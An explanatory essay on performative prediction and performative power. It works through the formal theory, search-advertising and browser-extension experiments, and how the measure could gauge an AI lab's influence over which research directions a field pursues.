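# Performative power as a measure of how much one lab's research choices move a field

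## Predictions that change what they predict

In performative prediction, using a model changes the data later used to judge it. Machine-learning researchers formalised the phenomenon in 2020, using examples that included banks and online platforms. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Something similar can happen in science when a large organisation forecasts which lines of research will succeed and then assigns money and people to them. Performative power, a measure that grew out of the theory, quantifies how much such an organisation can change the population its predictions are about.

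Suppose a leading AI lab builds a payoff predictor, a model of how well each research direction will succeed. The predictor gives one direction a high score, so the lab moves staff and computing power there, publishes early results and advertises jobs. Doctoral students in the field, meaning the research groups outside the lab, respond by choosing related topics, and group leaders rewrite their grant applications. Two years later, the lab refits the predictor to a new record of what worked. Some of the successes and failures in that record happened because the lab had backed the direction.

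Part of this effect comes from the lab's own work. A direction given ten times the computing power will tend to yield more results whatever anyone else does. The rest comes from how other researchers respond, and only that part is influence over their research. The published theory deals with borrowers, drivers and viewers of online video, so applying it to research directions is an extension.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

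A forecast can move the outcome closer to what it predicted or further away. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives an example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, so traffic there is no longer light.

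A lab's high score for a research direction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If two hundred outside groups follow the lab into a direction, they write shared software, build datasets and catch each other's mistakes. Their work can make a direction of middling promise succeed, and the lab's high score then looks correct. But a direction may also have a limited number of easy results. Early groups take them, later groups duplicate each other's work or face the harder problems that remain, and the average project does worse than forecast. The same direction can benefit from additional groups at first and suffer from crowding later. Whether the lab's attention helps or hurts should therefore be measured separately for each direction.

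Forecasters sometimes want their forecasts to turn out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them in time. A lab's warning that nobody will solve some safety problem could likewise draw in the people who solve it, and the lab would then look like a poor predictor if judged only on accuracy.

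Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach alters the activity it describes, and he concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome once the forecast is public, both between 0 and 1. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or more at ŷ = 0 and zero or less at ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some ŷ, and that forecast matches the outcome it causes. Robert Lucas raised a related concern in 1976, that statistical relationships economists estimate under one government policy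 may break down under another because people adjust to the change.

The 1954 argument depends on continuity, and a research community may not respond continuously to forecasts. Suppose groups enter a direction only when the lab puts its chance of success at 50% or more, and that 20% of projects succeed if they enter and 80% if they don't. Any forecast of 50% or more then leads to a 20% success rate, and any lower forecast leads to an 80% rate, so no forecast is correct. Even when the response is continuous, more than one forecast may be correct. If attention makes a topic succeed, either a forecast of 10% or one of 80% might come true, and the lab could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

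Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. A lab's forecast can have public effects even if the lab never publishes it, because the lab's hiring, spending and papers show outsiders what it expects.

### The distribution map, retraining and two kinds of solution

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. Its forecasts come from a model with adjustable parameters θ, which scores cases one at a time instead of issuing a single figure for a whole economy. For the payoff predictor, a case z would be one research project, with features x, such as topic and method, and an outcome y, such as whether it succeeded. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case, and Risk(θ, Q) is the average loss over a distribution of cases Q. Ordinary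 machine learning treats Q as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results when someone uses the model with parameters θ.

The map allows for changes in features as well as in outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books after discovering that a model of student success counts the books at home. Research groups that learn what a lab favours could similarly relabel their projects. The map is also causal. D(θ) describes the data that would follow if someone set the model to θ by intervention. This can differ from the data that followed a lab's past choices, because the lab and the field may both have been reacting to the same news.

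The map makes two simplifications that matter for research. It includes only the model's effect on the data, leaving out every other reason why data drift over time. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the lab uses it. This second assumption fits science badly, because going back to an older predictor does not undo discoveries or restore a research direction that a crowd has exhausted. Kehrenberg and colleagues also cover a "stateful" version of the theory, which drops this assumption but makes the problem harder.

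Retraining means fitting the model afresh to the data that arose under the last model. If θₖ is the model in use at round k, the next one is

θₖ₊₁ = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₖ)),

where "argmin" stands for the value of θ that makes the risk smallest. A stable model is one that is still the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

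An optimal model is the one with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A stable model does at least as well as any other candidate on the data that the stable model itself brought about. An optimal model does at least as well as any other candidate when each is tested on the data that its own use would bring about. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model when the loss is well behaved and the data change little enough in response to the model, but stability and optimality do not imply each other.

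Their example of a biased coin shows the gap, and it applies to research once the labels are changed. Suppose each project is of a favoured type (x = +1) or an unfavoured type (x = −1). A predictor with parameter θ gives each project a success probability of ½ + θx, and its loss is the squared error. The project's actual probability of success is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the real difference between the types and ε is the strength of the feedback from the predictor to the outcome. The theory calls the size of ε the sensitivity, meaning the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters.

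Retraining on data generated under θₖ gives θₖ₊₁ = μ + εθₖ. Setting the old and new values equal gives the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε). The loss of a model on its own data is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at the optimal model, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models are the same only if ε is zero.

With μ = 0.2 and self-fulfilling feedback of ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. With the same μ and crowding of ε = −0.2, it gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168, 0.1664 and so on, alternating above and below 0.1667 by less each time as it converges. The table compares the resulting models with a naive one that ignores feedback and uses θ = μ.

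| Feedback | Model | θ | Predicted success, favoured type | Actual success, favoured type | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling (ε = 0.2) | Naive | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| | Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| | Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| Crowding (ε = −0.2) | Naive | 0.200 | 70.0% | 66.0% | 0.2260 |
| | Stable | 0.167 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2222 |
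| | Optimal | 0.143 | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2214 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model in both settings, even though its forecasts are wrong and the stable model's are exactly right on the data they produce. Under self-fulfilling feedback, the optimal model overstates the favoured type's chances, which draws in effort and pushes the success rate further from one half, making outcomes easier to predict. Under crowding, it understates those chances, which keeps some groups away and lets more of the remaining projects succeed.

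A lab can test whether its predictor is stable by refitting it on results collected under that predictor and checking whether the parameters change. Optimality is much harder to certify, because the lab would have to know how the field would have behaved under every other predictor, and it observes only behaviour under the one it used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A payoff predictor can match its track record perfectly even if a neglected direction would have done well with the same backing, and the lab could not tell this from the record.

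### Learning and steering

There are thus two ways for a predictor to achieve a low loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by taking the model now in use, φ, and splitting the loss of a replacement θ into two terms:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by construction, since Risk(θ, D(φ)) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It is useful because it separates learning from steering. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss on the data as they are, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from the change in the data, and reducing it is steering.

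Suppose the lab in the self-fulfilling case moves from the stable model to the optimal one. Its loss on the existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the move is a mistake if judged only as learning. The resulting shift in the data then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833, so the overall improvement comes entirely from steering.

A lab can steer a field without intending to. Plain retraining uses only the data from the last round, so it does not optimize the bracketed term, though the field still moves. But a lab that tried a different predictor each year and kept whichever scored best on that year's results would be selecting partly for steering.

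Low loss also does not imply good research. In the example, projects of the unfavoured type succeed 25% of the time under the stable model and 23.3% under the optimal one. A field is easier to forecast when unfavoured projects reliably fail, so a predictor can lower its total loss by making them fail more often. How much a lab could gain this way depends on how far it can move the field. If the data do not respond to the predictor, the bracket is zero and the loss can be reduced only by learning.

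### AI's present part in choosing research

A research director whom everybody copies could start the loop without a machine making the forecast. Retraining in the exact sense requires a fitted model, and the evidence from 2026 shows AI carrying out a great deal of research while people still do most of the choosing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and that no part of the measured work is fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude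 models studied and rated how far AI had automated them. The share of work led by Claude had been under 1% in February. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision, which leaves open who decided that the task was worth doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places that decision at the most senior level of its employees' work, above designing an approach to a given goal.

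Models do better at working on a given problem than at picking between proposals. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a research problem and let them design the experiments. The best model needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human experts to reach the same score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers, and most models' choices were statistically hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the human raters had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had little room to think.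 A larger limitation is that *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' preferences, while a payoff predictor would have to forecast how the projects turned out.

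## What performative power measures

An organisation can gain from steering only if people respond to its predictions. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of the size of that response. They had digital platforms in mind, such as video sites and search engines, and wanted competition authorities to be able to use the measure without first deciding which firms compete in which market.

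### The definition

Performative power, written P, is the largest average change across a population that any action in a stated set would cause:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], where the sum runs over all units u in U.

An investigator chooses four of these ingredients. U is the set of units, the people or things whose response is being measured. For a video site, these could be viewers or creators. The data point z(u) records whatever the investigator cares about for unit u, such as the hours a viewer spends on one genre, or the length and topic of a creator's videos. The distance, dist, measures the size of a change from one data point to another. For viewing time, it can be the difference in hours. The action set F contains the actions the firm could take at a given moment, such as switching to a different ranking rule.

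The rest follows from those choices. The counterfactual outcome z_f(u) is the data point that unit u would have if the firm took action f. Nobody can observe the same viewer under two rankings at the same moment, so finding P is a problem of causal inference. E averages over chance, because a viewer may watch more in one week than another under the same ranking. The sum divided by |U| averages over the units. The supremum, "sup", then picks out the action with the largest average effect. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that no action's effect exceeds, which covers infinite sets that have no single largest member.)

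Suppose a site has four viewers, and z(u) is the number of hours viewer u spends per week on one genre. The site could switch from its current ranking to ranking A or ranking B.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Viewer 4 | Mean hours | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3.00 | |
| Ranking A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Ranking B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

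Here P is 1.5 hours. Ranking B changes both viewers' habits but leaves the mean at three hours, because the first viewer gains as much as the second loses. The definition averages the size of each unit's change, so gains and losses cannot cancel.

A value of P means little without the four choices behind it. P has the same units as the distance, so nobody can compare 1.5 hours on a video site with 0.2 clicks on a search engine. Adding a more drastic ranking to F can raise P but never lower it. P also depends on the ranking already in use. If that were ranking B and the other two rankings were the alternatives, P would be 1.75 hours.

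The investigator can measure P without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve, how many rivals it has or why people respond as they do. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a regulator who overlooks a competitor when defining a market. The regulator's count of firms would be wrong, but P would still reflect the competitor's effect on how users behave.

### Why one action gives a lower bound

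Finding P exactly would require measuring the effect of every action in F, which is rarely feasible. But P is the largest of these effects, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. Someone who tested only ranking A could conclude that P is at least 0.75 hours.

A second inequality makes this practical. An experiment usually observes each person under only one condition and compares the means of two groups. The difference in means cannot exceed the average size of the individual changes, so it is also a lower bound on P, though it may be a poor one. For ranking B, comparing means would show no difference, and the investigator could conclude only that P is at least zero.

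Experiments of this kind can therefore show that a firm has at least a certain amount of power, but not that it has little. An untested action might have a larger effect, or the tested action might have pushed people in opposite directions.

### How much steering can gain

P also limits how much an organisation can improve its predictions by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary learning selects from data D(φ), which arose under some earlier model φ, and let θ_PO be the optimal model. Let L be the most that the loss on a case can change per unit of change in the case's data. Hardt and colleagues proved that

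Risk(θ_SL, D(θ_SL)) ≤ Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) + 4LP.

This result requires F to contain every model the organisation could use, and z to contain both the features and the outcome of each case.

The proof starts with the distance between two distributions of data, which is the least average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance). Switching from the present model to any other moves the units by at most P on average, so the new distribution lies within P of the present one. Any two models' distributions are then at most 2P apart, since one can get from the first to the second by way of the present one. Moving a fixed model between two such distributions changes its average loss by at most 2LP. This gives three steps:

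Risk(θ_SL, D(θ_SL)) ≤ Risk(θ_SL, D(φ)) + 2LP

≤ Risk(θ_PO, D(φ)) + 2LP

≤ Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) + 4LP.

The first step changes the data on which θ_SL is evaluated, from the data it produces to D(φ), the data it was trained on. The second step holds because no model does better than θ_SL on D(φ). The third step changes the data on which θ_PO is evaluated, from D(φ) to the data it would produce. If φ is the model in use now, D(φ) is the present distribution, so each change covers a distance of at most P, and the same argument gives the tighter bound 2LP.

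The biased-coin example from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be. With self-fulfilling feedback (ε = 0.2) and equal numbers of favoured and unfavoured projects, the lab is at the stable model, θ = 0.25, and could switch to any θ between 0 and 0.5. Switching changes a project's chance of success by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If each project's luck is otherwise unchanged, at most five projects in a hundred change from success to failure or the reverse, so P is 0.05. The overall success rate stays at 50% because one type of project gains what the other loses. Flipping a project's result changes the squared error by at most 1, so L is 1 and the tighter bound is 0.10. The real gain from moving to the optimal model is 0.1875 − 0.1833, or about 0.004, which is a twenty-fourth of the bound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also caution that the bound need not be tight for every loss function.

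The result matters most for an organisation with little power. When P is close to zero, ordinary learning on current data is nearly as good as any strategy, so the organisation gains almost nothing by working out how people will respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such an organisation to a price taker in economics, a firm too small to affect the market price, and one with positive P to a price maker. A small P also keeps the two models close together if the loss curves upward around its minimum with strength at least γ (its "strong convexity"), because the distance between θ_SL and θ_PO is then at most √(8LP/γ). This second guarantee is weaker because of the square root, since P must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

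A large P does not prove that a site benefits from steering people. The site might be able to greatly change what people watch without making their choices any easier to predict.

Certifying that an organisation has little to gain from steering requires an upper limit on P, but experiments on individual actions give lower limits. An upper limit has to come from an argument about how far people could move. Hardt and colleagues give one for applicants who pay to change their features in order to win a favourable prediction. A rational applicant will spend no more than v, the value of the favourable prediction beyond that of the best alternative. If each unit of change costs at least one unit of money, no applicant moves more than v from the original features, so any two responses are at most 2v apart and P is at most 2v. This argument depends on the assumption that people respond rationally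 and at a known cost.

### Market share, prices and harm

Economists usually measure a firm's power by its share of a market or by its prices. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three firms scores 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The Lerner index is the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost, divided by the price. A firm that charges €10 for a product with a marginal cost of €6 scores 0.4.

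Hardt and colleagues argue that both indices fit digital platforms badly. The Lerner index compares the actual price with the price under perfect competition, but nobody knows what a perfectly competitive search engine or video site would look like. Many platforms also charge their users nothing. Share-based measures treat customers as slow to switch, although opening an account is usually free and takes minutes. These measures may also count dormant and active accounts equally. Neither index measures how a platform uses framing or habit to influence what people do.

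P still depends on share, but also on how much a platform can influence its users. If the users make up a fraction α of a wider population and do not affect one another, P for the whole population is at least α times P for the users alone. For example, a service that can redirect half of its users' choices but reaches only a tenth of the population can redirect at least 5% of the population's choices. A service that reaches 90% of the population may have no power at all if people ignore its recommendations. Competition can lower P, to zero in one theoretical model, but the number of competitors alone does not determine by how much.

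P does not measure harm either. A navigation service that sends drivers around an accident has a high P because it changes many journeys, but most of the drivers benefit. Hardt and colleagues see P as a way to flag situations that merit further investigation. To measure harm with P, an investigator would have to record what matters to people's welfare, choose a distance that tracks their losses and restrict F to actions the firm takes.

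The paper includes one case where the connection is exact. A firm accepts applicants whose score exceeds a threshold, and applicants can pay to raise their scores. Ordinary learning puts the threshold at the score where an applicant is as likely as not to be qualified. Once applicants respond, some people below that score pay to get over it. A firm that anticipates this raises the threshold by v, the most that anyone will pay. It then accepts exactly the people whose original scores met the old threshold, so its decisions become more accurate. This improvement comes at the applicants' expense, because those whose original scores fall between the two thresholds now have to pay to be accepted, and someone who started at the old threshold spends the whole value of being accepted.

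### A lower bound from search advertising

Hardt and colleagues took their first empirical estimate from *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (2015), in which Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam studied how an advertisement's position on a Google results page affects the number of clicks it gets. Comparing average clicks in the first and second positions gives the wrong answer, because the advertisements that reach the top differ from those that don't. Google ranks them by combining the advertiser's bid with its own assessment of quality, which depends largely on how many clicks Google expects. Even if an advertiser randomised its own bids, its position would still depend on what rivals bid that day.

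Narayanan and Kalyanam used a regression discontinuity to estimate how an advertisement's position affects its click rate. An advertisement takes the first position if its score beats its rival's and the second if it falls short. Close to that cut-off, the winners and losers should be alike in everything except position. They fitted a line relating click rate to score on each side of the cut-off, allowing for differences between keywords, and took the jump between the lines as the effect of position.

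Advertisers normally can't see each other's scores, so data for such a comparison are hard to get. Zimmerman (2015) explains in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article for Stanford's business school, that the data came from four large retailers that had been competitors. One had bought the other three, but for a time they kept advertising separately. The top positions drew about 20% more clicks than those directly below, while moving from third to second brought no increase. Some of the causal effects were only a third or a quarter of what simple correlations suggested.

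Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five clicks for every thousand times it appeared. The average click rate in the second position was 0.02326, so the move raised it by about 21%.

To turn this into a bound on P, Hardt and colleagues treated each search as a unit and let z(u) be the probabilities of clicking on each item. Their action set included every adjustment to the platform's scores no larger than the widest gap between any user's top two scores. One such adjustment swaps the top two items for every user. P is at least as large as the effect of that swap, so P ≥ 0.0048.

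The last step assumes no interference, meaning that what one viewer clicks on does not depend on what the platform shows others. This assumption is needed because the estimate comes from changes in position on separate searches, while the action in the definition changes all of them at once. If viewers copied one another, changing all the positions at once could have a larger effect than the separate effects suggest. It could have a smaller effect if, for instance, viewers shared a limited stock of some product. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the assumption is reasonable for search advertising over a short period, since people generally do not see each other's clicks. It is harder to defend among research groups, which read each other's papers and compete for the same grants.

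The definition of P allows for interference. The counterfactual outcome z_f(u) is whatever would happen to unit u if the firm took action f, including any effect that reaches u through other people. Interference is a problem only when inferring that outcome from changes made to a few units at a time.

The estimate is also limited because a regression discontinuity identifies the effect near the cut-off, where two advertisements have almost equal scores. Applying it to all searches assumes that position matters about as much when one advertisement is clearly better than the other. The result also comes from four retailers in one product category, so 0.0048 is best read as an illustration of the method.

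### Powermeter

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment designed to measure performative power directly, motivated by the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. An update to Google's search algorithm had moved rival services down the results and given Google's service a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The dispute was partly about how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

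The researchers had no control over Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension, Powermeter, that changed what users saw on their own computers. It worked on both Google and Microsoft's Bing. When a participant entered a search, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, applied it and then revealed the page. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. On Google, the extension either left the page alone or used one of six alternatives that swapped results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. It also stored the arrangement used for each search so that reloading the page would not change the order of the results.

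From September 2023 to January 2024, the researchers collected data on about 57,000 searches by 85 participants. They dropped each person's first four days of data, when participants might still have been conscious of the study, and any clicks that the extension could not classify reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

Moving the top Google result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the relative reduction as 42% in their summary and 44% in their detailed results. The table uses the detailed figures.

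| Change | Searches | Fall in click rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result moved down one place | All Google | 19 | 44% |
| Top result moved down two places | All Google | 27 | 63% |
| Second result moved down one place | All Google | 6 | 39% |
| Top result moved down one place | All Bing | 26 | 53% |
| Top result moved down one place, with advertisements and a shopping box added | Google searches with a shopping box | 25 | 66% |

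If the outcome is whether a user clicks on the result that Google would have put first, the largest effect across all Google searches gives P ≥ 0.27. This is far above the 0.0048 for advertisements, but much of the gap arises because people rarely click on advertisements. The relative effects are much closer.

Some of the figures are less reliable because they come from small samples. The Bing estimate comes from about 600 searches. The 66% comes from roughly 1,500 clicks, divided among the different arrangements, because only 3.2% of clicks were on pages where Google displayed a shopping box. The extension could hide items but not add them, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding advertisements and boxes by comparing pages that had them with pages where the extension had removed them. The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, and they may not search the way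 other people do. However, the Commission's decision had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop among a different group of users in the United Kingdom.

The experiment also assumed that searches were independent of each other, so that how the extension arranged one search did not affect a participant's behaviour on another. This would fail if people noticed the worse results and began to scroll further down every page. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and feedback from an initial trial gave no sign that people noticed them. Their figures therefore describe the immediate effect of modest changes. A search engine that consistently put worse results first might lose some of its users' trust, which would reduce its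 power.

The experiment also gave a real example of the echo chamber that stable models can create. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone would conclude that nearly any of these orders was correct. Relevance also mattered somewhat, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. The experiment could separate the effects of relevance and position only because the extension rearranged the results at random.

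### From the platform to the wider population

How much of a website's total traffic Google controls depends on both its effect on clicks and the share of visitors it sends, since people can also type in the address or use another search engine. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues combine the two in a thought experiment about a comparison-shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two places. The measured effect for the top place is 66%. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second place and, to be conservative, apply the smaller figure to both. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the traffic. If the site got only 10% of its referrals from Google, the same control over the results page would redirect less than 4%.

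A more recent experiment used a similar browser extension to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places on some results pages. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) followed 1,065 people in the United States for up to two weeks each, randomly assigning them to ordinary Google search, a version without the summaries, or Google's conversational AI Mode. About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks on unpaid links to outside websites when the extension removed the summary and 0.38 when they could see it, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8%. Clicking did not differ detectably between the two groups on searches that triggered no summary, and removing the summaries did not change how often people searched.

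The definition of performative power extends easily to Agarwal and Sen's experiment, though they do not present it as a measurement of performative power. The units are searches, the outcome is the number of unpaid clicks to outside sites, and the action is removing the summaries. The effect is 0.23 clicks on 42% of searches, which gives a lower bound on P of roughly 0.1 clicks per search. Because each person stayed in the same group throughout, this estimate includes any change in habits that carried over from one search to the next, whereas Powermeter's design had to assume there was no such carryover. The estimate still leaves out slower responses, such as publishers writing less because fewer people visit.

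The same experiment shows why power and harm need separate evidence. People who lost the summaries reported no difference in satisfaction with their searches, while publishers lost a large share of their visits because of the summaries. Agarwal and Sen note that their study does not define a market or establish a violation of competition law.

### What made measurement possible in search

Powermeter depended on random assignment being easy. Once a participant had installed the extension, each new search was another trial that took almost no extra work, and Google did not have to cooperate. The extension could also closely reproduce the action being studied, since a user sees the same page whether Google or the extension has swapped two links.

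The experiment also had many units. With 6,000 independent searches in a group, the 95% margin of error on a measured click rate of 43% is about 1.3 percentage points. With 60 searches it would be about 13 points, and a 19-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Searches by the same person are not fully independent, so the real margins are wider, but tens of thousands of clicks were more than enough to detect an effect that large.

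Finally, the outcome, a click, usually came within moments of a participant seeing the page, before they could compare it with anyone else's or websites could react to a change in their traffic. This speed is a large part of why the independence assumption was believable.

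## Applying the definition to a research field

Performative power is no harder to define for a research field, because the definition requires only a set of units, a set of actions, an outcome for each unit and a distance between outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the action and the outcome need not concern the same market, so a company that sells access to AI models could have performative power over what academics study. Performative power is harder to measure in research because research groups change direction far more slowly than people click on links, and they watch one another as they do it.

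The research version below extends the published theory, and its examples use invented numbers except where a source is cited. Philosophers of science have taken up the same concern without the formula. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) treats machine-learning systems that predict research directions as performative. It also identifies a shift in the use of machine learning, from carrying out research to setting the agenda.

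### Who counts as a unit

An investigator could take research groups, individual researchers or papers as the units, and the choice can change P a great deal. Suppose a field has one group of 40 people and nine groups of four, and a lab's announcement leads only the large group to change topic. The announcement has moved one of the ten groups and 40 of the 76 people, so it alone makes P at least 0.10 if the units are groups and at least about 0.53 if they are people.

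Papers work better as evidence of what groups were doing than as units. If a group writes a paper only because the lab publicised its topic, that paper does not exist in the alternative scenario, so there is nothing to compare it with.

The same units must appear in both scenarios, so the investigator should settle the list before the lab acts. A list of existing groups leaves out anyone the lab's action attracts from another discipline. To include them, the investigator could also list potential entrants and count "outside the field" as one of the topics.

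The list must exclude the lab's own staff. If 20 of the 100 groups belonged to the lab and the lab reassigned all of them, P would be 0.20 even if no outside group changed its work.

In practice, the boundary between a lab and the rest of its field is blurred. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) covers 14,686 papers from five conferences held between 2010 and 2019, and 3,399 of those papers had ties to both industry and academia. Excluding every group with a tie to the lab would remove some of the groups it influences most, but including them all would count some people whose work the lab directs. An investigator can calculate P both ways and report the difference.

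### Which actions, compared with what

In the original theory, an action usually means deploying a particular model. A lab can influence a field in many other ways, and each needs a stated alternative to be compared with.

| Action by the lab | Possible baseline | How outside research might change |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a result | Keeping it internal | Groups test or extend it |
| Releasing a model or tool | Restricting it to the lab's staff | Experiments that were too expensive become feasible |
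| Funding work on one topic | Offering the same money for any topic | Groups rewrite proposals to fit |
| Hiring specialists from the field | Leaving the posts empty | Groups lose the people who led a line of work |
| Dropping a topic | Continuing with it | Groups leave because jobs disappear, or enter because a strong rival has gone |

The measured effect depends on the baseline. Comparing grants for one topic with no grants combines two effects, since the money lets groups do more research and the conditions affect which research they do. Comparing the same grants with unrestricted grants of equal size isolates the effect of the conditions.

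A payoff predictor's scores affect outsiders only once the lab acts on them, so the lab must have some rule for turning scores into budgets, jobs and publications. The same predictor could barely affect the field under a rule that moves 2% of the lab's staff each year and transform it under a rule that moves half of them. The distribution map D(θ) is therefore well defined only if the rule stays fixed.

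The baseline must also describe the field at the date when the effect is measured. In the original definition, z(u) is a unit's data as they stand. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues instead compare each alternative with an explicit reference action. The difference hardly matters in search, where a click follows within moments, but a research field can change a lot in two years whatever the lab does. Suppose a field devotes 20% of its effort to a topic today, and in two years would devote 35% if the lab stayed silent and 45% if the lab promoted the topic. With promotion, the share rises 25 percentage points from today, but the promotion accounts for only 10 of them.

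*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines a related quantity, the steerability of consumption, as the expected outcome at a given time if a platform intervenes minus the expected outcome at that time under a base action. Unlike P, this is a difference between averages, so movements in opposite directions can cancel out.

P concerns what the lab could change from now on, so the baseline should not be a world in which the lab never existed. The lab cannot now choose that world, and comparing against it would attribute to the lab everything its former employees, software and papers have ever led to.

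### How long to wait

The theory does not specify how quickly people respond to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may settle within hours after a navigation service recommends new routes, while a bank's applicants may take years to adapt. Research groups probably adapt slowly too. Although a doctoral student can add an experiment within weeks, a group with a three-year grant may be unable to change its main topic until the grant ends.

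Suppose a lab's action would eventually shift 30% of the field's effort, and that other groups complete 40% of the remaining shift each year. The action would have shifted 12% of the effort after one year, 19% after two and 24% after three. An investigator who stopped measuring after one year would find less than half of the eventual effect.

For retraining, the natural horizon is the time between fits of the predictor. If the lab in this example refits every year, each new dataset reflects a partial response to the latest predictor and a continuing response to earlier ones. Modeling this requires the stateful version of the theory, in which each new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model. An investigator who wants to know where the field ends up should choose a longer horizon, even if the lab refits its predictor several times within it.

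### Moves that cancel out

The investigator still needs an outcome and a distance. If the question is what groups work on, the outcome can be how each group divides its effort. Let w_j(u) be the share of effort that group u would give to topic j under the baseline, and let w_j,f(u) be the share if the lab took action f. Performative power over topics is then

P_topic = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ ½ Σ |w_j(u) − w_j,f(u)|,

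where the first sum runs over groups and the second over topics. A group that moves entirely from topic A to topic B loses a share of 1 on A and gains a share of 1 on B, so the absolute differences add up to 2. Halving the sum gives 1, the fraction of the group's effort that moved.

The shares here are expected values. Suppose a group would choose between two topics by tossing a coin, whatever the lab did. Two independent tosses differ half the time, so comparing single outcomes could produce a distance of 0.5 even though the lab had no influence. The expected share of each topic is one half in both scenarios, so comparing expected shares correctly gives a distance of zero.

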